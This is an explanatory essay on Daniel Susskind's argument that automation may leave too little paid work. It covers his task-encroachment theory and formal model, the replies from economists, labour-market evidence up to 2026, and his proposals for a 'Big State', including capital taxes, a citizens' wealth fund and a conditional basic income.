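# Daniel Susskind's A World Without Work and the Case for a "Big State"

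## Why Susskind thinks there may not be enough work

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology affects paid work. He began as a government adviser, in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and then the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street, where his undergraduate economics gave him little help in thinking about the future of work. He returned to Oxford for a doctorate on the subject and is now Professor of Business at Gresham College in London. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2020) argues that machines will take over more and more of what people do for a living, until there is not enough well-paid work for everyone who wants it. Since most people live on their wages, he concludes that a "Big State" will have to distribute much of the income that the labour market distributes now. He wants the state to have a large role in distribution but does not want to revive the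 central planning of production.

Despite the book's title, Susskind expects people to keep doing some tasks even at the end of the century, because those tasks are too hard to automate, or not worth automating, or because customers would rather have a person do them. But he doubts there will be enough of these tasks to employ everyone. He describes a "gradual withering" of demand for human work, like that in farming and manufacturing, which still employ people and produce more than ever, but with far fewer workers. His argument therefore doesn't depend on machines that can do everything. In 2020 he found it hard to believe a survey in which computer scientists gave even odds of such machines within forty-five years, though Susskind (2026), a Gresham lecture also titled *A World Without Work*, calls a much faster version of that scenario possible.

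### A long record of false alarms

People have made this argument many times before and been wrong, and anyone who makes it now has to address that. During the Industrial Revolution the Luddites smashed machines that they thought would take their work, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In 1940 the *New York Times* called the debate over technological unemployment an old argument. In a talk at the Oxford Martin School a week after the book came out, Susskind (2020) said he had found an article on the subject in that paper for almost every decade since 1920.

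Yet the mass unemployment never came. British unemployment has gone up and down since 1760, but Susskind (2025), in *Automation Anxiety*, finds no lasting unemployment caused by technology. He does think the Luddites had a point, because new machines can make jobs worse without changing how many there are. Pay suffered although productivity rose, and skilled crafts such as hand weaving became low-skilled jobs.

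John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) used it for the unemployment that results when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He wasn't very worried, calling it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicting that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. Susskind (2026) complains in *Work, Out of Reach* that Keynes gave no reason why the new uses for labour might fail to appear, and his own theory is an attempt to supply one.

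Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, was gloomier. Horses had been central to economic life for thousands of years, but after the combustion engine arrived, it took only until 1912 for cars to outnumber them in New York. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had. He argued in part, in a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, that a machine could in principle replace any worker who does a job "by following specific instructions". Twenty years later, economists used that condition to distinguish work that machines could do from work that they couldn't, and Susskind's case depends on showing that the distinction no longer holds.

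### Two forces, and jobs as bundles of tasks

Susskind explains why earlier fears did not come true by dividing technology's effect on work into two forces. The substituting force displaces people from particular tasks and lowers demand for their work. The complementing force raises demand for people at tasks that have not yet been automated. The overall amount of work for people depends on which force is larger, and so far the complementing force has been. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, thinks the repeated mistaken fears are understandable, because it is easy to see a machine doing what a worker used to do, while the extra demand appears elsewhere and in several forms.

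For a long time, economists' standard models had no room for this distinction. Susskind (2021) recounts in *Technological Unemployment* that the leading model of the late twentieth century had two kinds of worker, high-skilled and low-skilled, and technology that made workers more productive. It could explain why graduates' pay pulled ahead of everyone else's, but in it new technology could lower a worker's wage only relative to other people's, never in absolute terms. Economists couldn't use such a model to ask whether technology might leave people without work, because its assumptions ruled that out.

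One of the book's examples of the complementing force is weaker than the idea it illustrates. American banks installed cash machines and ended up with more tellers, supposedly because the machines allowed banks to open more branches, where tellers did more valuable work. Chace, in *Technological unemployment and economists*, a review of the book, calls the story almost certainly untrue. He attributes the new branches to a 1994 law that let more banks operate across state lines, and notes that branch numbers did not rise in the same way in Europe. If he is right, this mainly weakens the case of the optimists, who have used the story for years as evidence that automation creates work.

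### The routine-task hypothesis and its failure

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed what became known as the Autor-Levy-Murnane hypothesis. They broke jobs down into tasks. A lawyer, for instance, reads documents, advises clients and argues in court, and a machine might take over one of these tasks but not the others. They argued that machines could readily do "routine" tasks but would struggle with the rest. A task is routine in their sense, whether or not it is dull, if a person can explain how they do it, because a programmer can then turn the explanation into instructions. If the person's knowledge is tacit, meaning they can do the task but can't explain how, the programmer can't write those instructions.

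The hypothesis explained why, from the 1980s onwards, the best-paid and worst-paid jobs in many countries had grown as a share of employment while those in the middle shrank, a pattern that had puzzled economists. Clerical and other mid-level work consisted largely of routine tasks. Professional work called for judgement, and much low-paid work needed dexterity or dealing with people, which Susskind told Fitch in an interview about the book is just as hard to put into rules. The theory was also reassuring because it left people many tasks that machines seemed unable to do.

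Susskind objects that machines then began to do tasks that economists had classed as non-routine. Their examples had included driving, medical diagnosis and recognising a bird at a glance, and by the late 2010s systems could do each of these at least in part. Susskind attributes their mistake to an outdated picture of how computers work. In the 1980s his father, Richard Susskind, built a legal "expert system" by questioning the leading authority on a difficult statute and turning the answers into an enormous decision tree. Susskind says his father would have ruled out a computer ever beating the world chess champion, since a grandmaster can't explain where his moves come from. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, examining up to 330 million moves a second rather than imitating how he thought.

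His main example from medicine is a system that Stanford researchers published in 2017, which judged from a photograph whether a mole or freckle was cancerous. They trained it to find statistical patterns in 129,450 clinical cases rather than asking dermatologists for their rules. It matched the accuracy of twenty-one leading dermatologists. The system is now dated, but the reasoning it illustrates still holds. If a machine can learn a task from examples, it no longer matters that the expert can't explain the task. This removes the restriction in Leontief's argument, and with it the economists' reason for thinking that non-routine work was safe.

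Susskind reports a flaw in the Stanford result. Some of the training photographs included a ruler, and doctors are more likely to measure a mole that already worries them, so the system may partly have learned to detect rulers. He replies that it still appeared to outperform doctors on photographs it had not seen before. This only partly addresses the problem, because new photographs can contain rulers too. But his argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of one system.

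A review in UnHerd objected more generally that tools have always made rare skills routine. With a ruler and compass anyone can draw a good square or circle, and a camera records a landscape in more detail than a painter can. People kept their jobs through all of that, and the reviewer asked why AI should be different. Susskind would have to show that AI was taking over tasks faster than any earlier technology had, the reviewer wrote, and the book didn't show it. That was a fair criticism on the evidence of 2020. The reviewer also doubted that methods suited to games and pattern recognition would work in most other fields, which is much harder to sustain now that machines draft legal contracts, compose music and write news reports. Even so, a machine's ability to do a task doesn't determine what happens to employment, and to explain that Susskind needs the other half of his theory.

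### How the complementing force could weaken

Susskind relies on a trend he calls task encroachment, in which machines gradually spread into tasks once done by people, whether the tasks call for manual skill, reasoning or a feel for other people's emotions. He doesn't try to draw up a better list of human and machine tasks, because he thinks any such list goes out of date about as fast as people can write it. Everyone in the debate can see that task encroachment strengthens the substituting force. Susskind's own addition is that it also gradually weakens the complementing force, which he divides into three effects.

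The productivity effect is the most direct. A satnav helps a taxi driver provide a better service by finding the way through unfamiliar streets, and if some of the gain reaches passengers as lower fares, they may take more taxis. But this helps drivers only as long as a person is the better choice for driving the car. Susskind pointed out that once software can drive more cheaply and safely, it no longer matters how good the driver is with a satnav. The same happened in candle-making long ago. A modern craftsman may be faster than his ancestors were, but this makes almost no difference to employment because machines make the candles.

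In the bigger-pie effect, technology makes a country richer, its people spend more, and somebody has to produce what they buy. The British economy is more than a hundred times the size it was three centuries ago, which largely explains why displaced workers found other jobs. Yet rising output doesn't always increase employment. By Susskind's figures, British farms produce about five times what they did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. Manufacturing produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 60 per cent fewer workers.

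Those figures cover two sectors, and the people who left them mostly found work in others. This was the changing-pie effect. As people grow richer, they want different things and firms find different ways of making them, which creates new kinds of task. A farmer in 1900 could hardly have guessed how many people would work in healthcare or information technology. For demand to fall across the whole economy, this effect must also weaken, and Susskind's evidence for that is thinner. He notes that AT&T had 758,611 employees when it was the most valuable American company in 1964, while Apple had only 132,000 when it held that position in 2018. But AT&T ran a national telephone network largely with its own staff, whereas Apple pays other firms to assemble its phones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much work each business supports in total. A broader and more relevant figure from his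 talk is that industries created in the twenty-first century accounted for only half a per cent of US employment.

All three effects depend on the same step from demand for goods to demand for human work. More demand for goods means more demand for the tasks that go into them, but machines might do those tasks instead of people. Susskind calls the belief that people will always be the best choice for the new tasks the "superiority assumption". It was reasonable for three hundred years, and optimists relied heavily on it without having to defend it. "Best" here means cheapest for a given output, which depends on wages as well as skill. A person who is worse than a machine at everything might still find work by accepting less pay, but that pay might be too low to live on.

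Economists have a serious reply, which is that displaced workers can move to new tasks. In a 2018 model, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo allowed for an outcome in which technology impoverishes workers, and named it the "horse equilibrium" in honour of Leontief. Their model can avoid this outcome because displaced workers become cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent new and more complex tasks for them. Unlike horses, which could only pull loads, people can learn to do something else. Susskind responds that horses became cheap too, but nobody invented new tasks for them because they had nothing left to offer that a machine couldn't do better, however cheap they were. He grants that people are still far from that position, but the model assumes that they will stay far from it, and task encroachment is a reason to doubt the assumption. This is a good reply to anyone who treats new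 tasks as a guarantee, though it doesn't show that they will run out.

There is some direct evidence that the substituting force can outweigh the complementing force. Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and Susskind cites their estimate that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The estimate covers one technology over seventeen years and doesn't show a general decline in the demand for labour, but such losses were impossible in the older models.

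### Frictional and structural unemployment

Susskind expects frictional technological unemployment well before the complementing force fails. It arises when there is enough work but displaced people can't or won't take it. He attributes it to three mismatches, including one of skills, where workers lack the training for the available jobs, and one of place, where the jobs are somewhere else. He argues that where people live matters more than ever when they look for work, although some writers in the early days of the internet predicted that distance would stop mattering.

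Susskind also describes an identity mismatch, in which people would rather stay unemployed than take work that doesn't fit how they see themselves. Some American men who lost factory jobs won't take what economists call "pink-collar" work, in fields where women hold most of the posts. Susskind reports that women make up 92.2 per cent of nurses and 82.5 per cent of social workers. In South Korea half of the unemployed are graduates, and he suggests that some are holding out for the kind of job they expected a degree to lead to.

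Leontief feared structural technological unemployment, in which there is too little demand for human work at a wage people would accept, and retraining or moving house won't help. Susskind treats it as the far end of a scale, with falling pay and less secure jobs coming earlier. If demand drops far enough, some people will stop working because the wages on offer are too low to be worth taking. This is a more modest idea than a world in which the jobs have vanished, and easier to believe. The threat is also harder to measure, because part of the damage would show up in pay and conditions before it reached the unemployment rate. Susskind thinks it would be serious even if only 15 or 20 per cent of people were without decently paid work.

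In 2020, Susskind expected the complementing force to stay ahead for the next decade or so in almost every economy. In February 2026, he still thought frictional unemployment would matter most for now and in the medium run. He therefore puts education first among near-term remedies and reserves the Big State's larger role for when training no longer leads to a job.

### Four problems that follow

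A country with too little work could still be rich. Susskind calculates that dividing world output equally would already have given everyone about $10,720 in 2020, and he regards technological unemployment as a by-product of success in producing enough to live on. But wages are the main way people get a share of what an economy produces, and the problem of distribution is how to share it if wages fail.

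Money alone wouldn't deal with the problem of contribution. Susskind told Fitch that people accept a common pot partly because everyone who can is seen to contribute to it through work and taxes. Without that work, some people will appear to live off others. This is why he would attach conditions to a basic income. The book's introduction lists only inequality, power and purpose as the problems ahead, but the April 2026 lecture treats contribution as a separate problem.

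Another problem is that people who get a sense of purpose from their jobs could lose it. Susskind suspects that fewer people get this from work than is commonly supposed, and notes that some who lost their jobs in the pandemic were relieved. The last problem is power. The companies that build the machines may gain political influence that competition law, which focuses on prices and profits, was never meant to control. Workers, meanwhile, would lose influence, because threatening to stop work gives them little leverage when employers no longer need them.

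## The formal model, its critics and the work that might remain

Susskind worked out his argument mathematically before he wrote the book. *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) describes a small economy in which machines can take on the complex tasks that economists had thought safe for people, and in which wages eventually fall to zero. The model is simple enough for readers to see which assumptions produce that result, and so which ones a critic could reject to avoid it.

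### Two kinds of capital

Every good in this economy takes two tasks to make. "Traditional" capital does one and can do nothing else, and either a worker or "advanced" capital does the other. In a taxi ride, for example, the car is traditional capital, and either a driver or software does the driving. A better car makes the driving more valuable in both cases.

Susskind arranges the goods along a line from 0 to 1 by how complex the contested task is. At each point i, A(i) is a worker's productivity divided by advanced capital's. It rises along the line because workers are more productive relative to machines at complex tasks. Firms choose whichever does the work more cheaply, so they hire a worker wherever A(i) exceeds the wage divided by the return on advanced capital (the rent they would pay to use it). This produces a single cut-off, with machines doing the contested task for every good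 to the left of it and people for every good to the right.

The position of the cut-off also depends on spending. Consumers spend the same amount on every good, and a fixed fraction of that money, ψ, pays for the contested task. Owners of traditional capital receive the rest. With the cut-off at i, workers help make a fraction 1 − i of the goods, so the labour share is ψ(1 − i), and advanced capital earns ψi. If L is the number of workers and K_A the stock of advanced capital, the wage relative to the return on advanced capital must equal ((1 − i)/i)(K_A/L). The cut-off is therefore the point where

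A(i) = ((1 − i)/i)(K_A/L).

The left side rises with i and the right side falls, so there is only one such point.

This example uses invented numbers, not Susskind's. Suppose A(i) = 0.5 + i, K_A/L = 1 and ψ = 0.6. Both sides of the equation equal 1 at i = 0.5, so that is the cut-off. If advanced capital becomes 3.75 times as productive at every task, A(i) is divided by 3.75 and the cut-off moves to i = 0.75, where both sides equal one third.

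| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wage relative to the return on advanced capital | 1 | 1/3 |
| Labour share | 30% | 15% |
| Advanced capital's share | 30% | 45% |
| Traditional capital's share | 40% | 40% |

Output rises by about 65 per cent, but workers get half their former share of it, so their pay buys about 18 per cent less. If traditional capital had doubled in productivity instead, the cut-off would not have moved and everyone's income would have risen by about 32 per cent. More productive advanced capital doesn't always lower real pay in this version of the model. If workers' advantage rose steeply enough with complexity, machines would take over few additional tasks, and cheaper goods could leave workers better off.

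### Why wages fall towards zero

In the dynamic version, advanced capital becomes more productive at a steady rate, and people save part of their income to build more of it. Normally each extra machine would add less than the one before and saving would decline, but here the machines keep spreading to more goods, which maintains the return on building them. The cut-off moves to the right, and the economy can't reach a steady state until the cut-off gets to 1 and no work is left for people.

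Wages fall because a worker at the cut-off has to cost the same as a machine doing the same work. In the long run, saving keeps the return on each unit of advanced capital steady while that unit becomes more and more productive. The cost of doing any given task by machine therefore falls towards zero, and the wage falls with it. Owners of capital end up with all the income. David Autor, one of the economists behind the routine-task hypothesis, wrote with Anna Salomons that labour in this model has "no place left to hide". Susskind shows that the result still holds if machines wear out and need replacing.

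Susskind derives the end point with algebra but has to simulate the path towards it, and he notes that the simulated results do not hold for every choice of numbers. The larger doubts are about the model's assumptions. Workers never get better at their tasks, and if their productivity grew as fast as the machines', wages would not fall towards zero. The range of goods is also fixed, so no new kinds of task appear. Consumers always divide their spending equally between goods and don't care who makes them, while machines improve without limit at everything workers do. These assumptions largely exclude the changing-pie effect. The model shows that wages could collapse under ordinary economic reasoning, but not how likely this is.

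### The reply from new tasks

The main reply, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), drops the assumption that the range of tasks is fixed. In its model, firms can direct research at either automating existing tasks or creating new ones. The simplest tasks disappear as more complex ones arrive, and people always start with the advantage in the newest ones. Because automation makes labour cheaper, the economy can correct itself, with new tasks appearing as fast as machines take over old ones.

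However, if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms automate everything. In a shorter summary, also called *The Race between man and machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo say that new tasks need not keep pace with automation and that the correcting force may not be strong enough.

Susskind's objection that they have assumed the point in dispute dates from his doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016). He agrees there that a growing variety of tasks could help workers, and shows this by extending the range of goods in his own model. But this helps them only if the new goods are added at the end of the range where people have the advantage.

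The invented numbers above illustrate how many new goods this assumption requires. After advanced capital becomes 3.75 times as productive, the line of goods would have to become six and a half times as long to bring the labour share back to 30 per cent. This calculation supposes that workers' advantage keeps rising at the same rate along the new stretch. If it rose faster, fewer new goods would be enough, but if machines were better at the new tasks, no number of new goods would restore the old share.

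In the thesis, Susskind also questions the evidence that new tasks are appearing. Acemoglu and Restrepo pointed out that about 70 per cent of software developers in 2000 had new job titles. Susskind replies that a new title may cover a fresh combination of old tasks, and he wonders whether writing code is a different task from other writing or the same one in another language. His reply seems too sceptical about the past, since software gave work to a great many people, whatever one calls the tasks. His objection is stronger for the future, because the new tasks of the past appeared when machines could do few of them.

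### What people might do if machines could do everything

In 2025 Susskind considered a more extreme case, in which machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. This is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He concluded that some paid work would remain, for three kinds of reason.

He calls one of these the general equilibrium limit, and it rests on comparative advantage. Suppose Lionel Messi, the best footballer in the world, were also the fastest knitter. He still shouldn't knit for a living, because every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income, so there is work for slower knitters. Similarly, leaving people idle could be wasteful even if machines were better at everything. Cost already keeps some capable machines out of use. Robots can fold laundry, for example, but a human cleaner is cheaper.

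Susskind objects that even if workers keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, the wage may still be too low to live on. In his 2017 model, workers always do the tasks at which they have the comparative advantage, and their wages still fall towards zero. The Messi example also depends on there being only one Messi. He gives up a lot by knitting because his time is scarce, whereas a firm that can cheaply build another machine gives up very little by setting it to knit.

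Preference limits arise where customers want a person to do the work. Chess is his best example, because people turned out to care who was playing as well as how good the moves were. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, after training itself for a day, could beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one, and it was no longer clear that a human partner added anything. Yet chess became more popular than it had been since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972.

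Susskind thinks people may value human work for its beauty, the achievement it represents, or the fellow feeling behind it. He told Fitch about diners at fine restaurants who felt short-changed on learning that a capsule machine had made their coffee, although people in blind tests struggle to tell the difference. He is more doubtful when professionals say that clients come to them for the personal touch. Accountants often told him this, and he would reply that their clients wanted their tax affairs done well and would go elsewhere if a cheaper service did them better. He thinks empathy limits automation only where people want someone to feel what they are going through, as a dying patient might, because a machine may recognise distress very accurately without feeling anything.

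But tastes can change, and Susskind doubts that people will always prefer a human doctor, no matter how much better the machine becomes. They might even come to prefer machine-made art. Another difficulty is that an activity a great many people enjoy, such as chess, may provide a living for very few.

Still, the 2017 model's most pessimistic result, in which the average wage falls to zero, depends on people eventually not caring who does the work. If consumers always spent a tenth of their income on goods that they insisted a person help to make, then with ψ at 0.6 the labour share could never fall below 6 per cent. That share is small, but the economy would keep growing, so the average wage would eventually rise. Even then, inequality between workers and owners of capital could be enormous.

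The moral limits cover tasks that people think a human being ought to do, whether or not they would enjoy the service more. Many hold this view about firing a weapon or passing a prison sentence. Some argue that only a person can bear responsibility for such a decision, others that people should be judged by other people. With AGI, Susskind adds the broader task of making sure that a machine's aims match human values. He thinks these limits are fragile wherever the moral argument gives any weight to results, because a large enough improvement could outweigh the objection to using a machine. Someone who cares only about how the decision is made could still object, though machines would make that conviction increasingly hard to keep. Requiring a judge to approve every sentence would also leave open how many judges the courts need.

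### From doubting AGI to planning for it

A reader's notes on the book, *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work (2020) Summary of Key Arguments* (2020), quote Susskind's warning about "an army of industrious hedgehogs" rather than one "omnipotent fox". The image comes from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Many narrow systems, each good at one task, could together do what Susskind feared. He told Fitch that he was "skeptical that we will achieve AGI any time soon".

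By 2025 Susskind thought there were good reasons to discount the predictions of AI company leaders, but he also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that investment in the technology had reached ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project. In his April 2026 lecture, he said it was possible but not inevitable that AI would outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years, as those leaders claimed. He gave no probability, but even this cautious statement is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the complementing force would outweigh the substituting force for a decade or so. If AGI arrived in about five years, governments could rely on retraining only briefly before they needed another policy.

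His 2026 book, *What Should My Children Do?*, offers advice for people who have to make choices before anyone knows the answer. Richard Murnane, another of the economists behind the routine-task hypothesis, reviewed it in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*. Murnane (2026) reports that Susskind says there are no "future-proof skills" and tells parents not to steer children towards particular careers they hope will stay well paid. Susskind wants children to learn literacy, numeracy and critical thinking, as well as how to use AI well. According to Penguin Random House's online summary of the book, he also argues that schools should teach and test both, and train attention as a skill.

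Murnane finds most of this sensible but thinks Susskind too dismissive of the idea that AI will make "soft skills" such as teamwork more valuable. He cites research by Ben Weidmann and David Deming showing how much those skills matter. But their paper dates from 2020, so it can't show how later chatbots will affect the value of those skills.

The book also applies the preference limit to the future, suggesting that AGI could raise the value of care work, teaching, nursing and the arts because people want a human being involved. What Susskind called "technological overcrowding" in 2020 could offset this, as displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs and push down pay and conditions there. The outcome would depend on how fast demand for human care grew compared with the number of people looking for such work. Good preparation may help one child get one of those jobs without increasing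 the number available.

### Capability and jobs in 2026

Evidence on what machines can do has moved strongly in Susskind's favour. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, rather than on exam questions, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That rise over thirteen months is much faster than the "gradual" encroachment described in Susskind's 2020 book.

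*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market, found that AI was improving rapidly at many kinds of text-based work. AI did only somewhat worse on tasks that take people longer, so workers may gain little protection by moving to the harder parts of their jobs. This is close to what Susskind means by task encroachment. The study also warns that an occupation will not necessarily disappear just because AI can do many of its tasks.

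The evidence on jobs is much less clear. In the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other work, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses came mainly in jobs where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, as one would expect from the substituting force. But a relative fall among the young does not amount to a shortage of work across the economy.

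In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In occupations with high use, they estimate a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023, and they detect no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, by contrast, had found that employment adjusted more than pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, their result fits Susskind's expectation that pay would fall before people lost their jobs. However, the biggest effects were among the lowest earners, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal wage growth could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

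Other evidence from late 2026 is similarly mixed. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. In November, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) described an effect that was becoming visible but was smaller than one might expect. Murnane notes that demand for workers is falling in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping but rising in engineering, data science and construction. The complementing force is therefore still creating work, as Susskind said it would at this stage.

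Timing explains some of the gap between capability and jobs. The ADP records run to September 2025 and the Apollo data end the same year, so neither study could measure the effects of the agents that did so well on freelance projects in November 2026. Firms also need time to reorganise around a new technology. For this reason, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects jobs to change radically. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse in employment, but a weaker one against Susskind's model, in which people lose work gradually and the problem is where the process ends.

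## How the Big State would share income

In 2020 Susskind did not think automation called for a basic income yet, although he backed a temporary one when the pandemic struck. He told Fitch that education mattered most for the next couple of decades; the Big State is his plan for the period after that. In education, he wanted to change how and when people learn as well as what they learn, because classrooms look much as they did a century ago and most people study seriously only when they are young.

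Susskind doesn't think larger versions of today's welfare systems would be enough. *A brave new workless world* (2020), a strategy+business review of the book, explains that these systems exist to nudge people back into work, which doesn't help if there is no work. They also depend on most people having jobs most of the time, because workers' taxes help support those without jobs.

The economist Carlsson-Szlezak (2020), in *Book Interview*, suggested to Susskind that falling prices might share out some of the gains from automation without the state. Automation gave drivers better and cheaper cars, for example, without making carmakers hugely profitable. Susskind admitted that the book doesn't treat this systematically, but replied that education and healthcare have become more expensive, especially in the United States, and that low prices are little use to people without enough income. His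 point about income is stronger, because AI may yet make education and healthcare cheaper too.

### Taxing what keeps its value

Susskind would raise taxes on people whose capital keeps its value. These include shareholders and other owners of property, as well as highly paid people who do work that machines can't yet do, because he counts skills as "human capital". getAbstract adds large companies to the list in its review of the book.

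The example below again uses invented numbers, not Susskind's, to show how much such taxes might have to raise. As in the earlier example, output stays at 100 while the labour share falls from 30 to 15 per cent. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent throughout and initially taxes income from capital at 15 per cent.

| | Before | After, same tax rates | After, capital tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
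| Wages after tax | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Capital income after tax | 59.5 | 72.25 | 59.5 |
| Tax revenue | 19.5 | 17.25 | 30 |
| Revenue available to replace lost wages | – | – | 10.5 |

At the old rates, revenue falls even though output hasn't, because income has moved from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Workers also take home 10.5 less. The government needs 30 to restore its revenue and replace that lost pay. The tax on wages raises 4.5, so the other 25.5 has to come from capital income of 85, which requires a rate of 30 per cent. That is double the old rate, but the owners of capital still keep 59.5, as they did before, because the extra tax takes only what they gained from the fall in the labour share.

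Growth would make this easier. If output doubled while the labour share halved, total wages would not fall. With only the 65 per cent growth in the earlier example, revenue at the old tax rates would rise by about 9 while after-tax wages fell by less than 4, so the government could replace the lost wages without raising any rate. Workers' incomes would then stay the same while those of capital owners grew, and closing that gap would require higher taxes.

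A basic income for everyone costs far more than replacing lost wages. *Could a universal basic income save the world?* (Watkins, 2020) reports that in March 2020 Susskind proposed a temporary payment of £1,000 a month to each person, costing £66 billion a month. Over a year that would have been about 36 per cent of Britain's national income. To raise another 36 instead of 10.5, the government in the illustration would need a capital tax of 60 per cent. The net cost would be lower, because a basic income would replace some existing benefits and the government could tax part of it back from the rich. Even so, the cost leads critics to doubt that any country can afford one. *Universal basic income and Covid-19* (Prabhakar, 2020) quotes Luke Martinelli's verdict that "an affordable UBI is inadequate, and an adequate UBI is unaffordable". Martinelli was writing about Britain in 2017, and the same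 payment would take half as large a share of an economy twice the size.

These sums hold only if capital stays where the government can tax it. Kenworthy argues in *The Good Society* that tax revenues stopped rising in nearly all rich countries around 1990, probably mainly because it became easier for people and firms to move money to countries with lower taxes. If a tenth of the capital income in the illustration escaped the tax, the rate on the rest would have to rise from 30 per cent to a third to raise the same amount, which would give more owners a reason to leave. Higher taxes could also discourage people from saving to build new machines, and that saving drives growth in Susskind's 2017 model.

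The Big State could tax multinational companies according to where they do business, regardless of where they report their profits. Stiglitz (2020), in *The Starving State*, describes how American states divide a company's profits using its sales, employment and capital in each state. As an adviser to President Clinton, he campaigned without success for the same system worldwide. In an economy with little human work, employment would be a poor guide to where a company operates, and the company could move its machines to reduce its tax. Sales would be the best basis for the tax, because customers are much harder to move.

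A government also has to be willing to impose these taxes. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents the owners of capital and may either share income with workers or repress them.

### Giving citizens a share of the capital

Taxing capital income every year leaves the ownership of capital as it was, and Susskind would also like to spread that ownership. He wants a Citizens' Wealth Fund, through which the state would hold a stake in traditional capital on everyone's behalf, similar to the way mass education gave more people valuable skills. His precedents are Norway's fund, worth about a trillion dollars in 2020, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, worth about $60 billion. Norway spends money from its fund through the government budget, whereas Alaska pays residents directly. *Free Money* puts the Alaskan payment at $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

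A fund has a great advantage over wages in the future Susskind describes, because its income would rise as more of the economy's earnings went to capital. But it would have to be enormous to support people by itself. A trillion dollars came to roughly $185,000 for each Norwegian, and a 3 per cent return on that is about $5,600 a year, far too little to live on in Norway. Both funds also began with oil money. A government without oil would need to buy its stake or make companies hand over shares. In the 1970s, the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that firms gradually transfer ownership to funds controlled by workers. Furendal (2022), in *Work, Justice and Collective Capital Institutions*, defends a scheme of this kind on grounds of equality and democracy.

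Buying a stake in capital would be slow. If a government invested 1 per cent of national income every year, and the investments grew three percentage points faster than the economy, the fund would be worth about 27 per cent of national income after twenty years. A 3 per cent payout would then distribute less than 1 per cent of national income a year. It would therefore be risky to wait until education has stopped working before starting the fund. A government would want to buy before capital became much more valuable, and Susskind now thinks AGI could arrive within five to ten years.

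The book also gives the state a role in supporting people who still have jobs. strategy+business mentions laws to reduce hours and raise wages. Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people. Higher minimum wages are riskier because, in Susskind's model, firms replace workers wherever a machine is cheaper, and raising wages makes machines the cheaper option for more tasks. American tax law already encourages this replacement by favouring investment in capital over labour, so raising taxes on capital might protect some jobs as well as bring in revenue.

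### A basic income with conditions

Susskind likes that people would receive a universal basic income (UBI) whether or not they had a job, but he objects to paying it without conditions. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who said it is "unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others". In Susskind's view, a UBI would solve the problem of distribution but not the problem of contribution.

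Under Susskind's conditional basic income (CBI), people who could no longer contribute through paid work would do so through activities that their community values. According to strategy+business, these might include artistic and cultural work, political activity, education, running a household and caring for others. Susskind admits that it is hard to say exactly what should count, and he would leave the decision to communities. A community would also have to decide who belongs to it, and larger payments would give existing members more reason to keep newcomers out.

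To show that people already do valuable things without pay, Susskind points to the 15 million Britons who volunteer regularly, about half the number in paid work. Andy Haldane of the Bank of England valued their work at about £50 billion a year, similar to the energy sector. But that is only about £3,300 per volunteer, compared with the £12,000 a year per person that his emergency payment would have cost. Contributions wouldn't need to match the payment pound for pound, though the gap might matter to taxpayers. These people also volunteer without being made to, which a supporter of UBI could take as evidence that conditions are unnecessary.

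Elster's objection also loses some of its force as machines take over more work. In a heavily automated economy, someone on a basic income would live mostly off the output of machines, as would someone who had inherited shares in them. If it is unfair to receive that income without contributing, it is unfair in both cases. *Reforming benefits* makes a related complaint about existing welfare, that governments demand reciprocity from the poor far more than from the rich. Susskind could answer that the contribution problem is about what holds a society together, and that voters may resent an idle neighbour more than an idle shareholder. That may well be true, but public opinion could change once few people had jobs.

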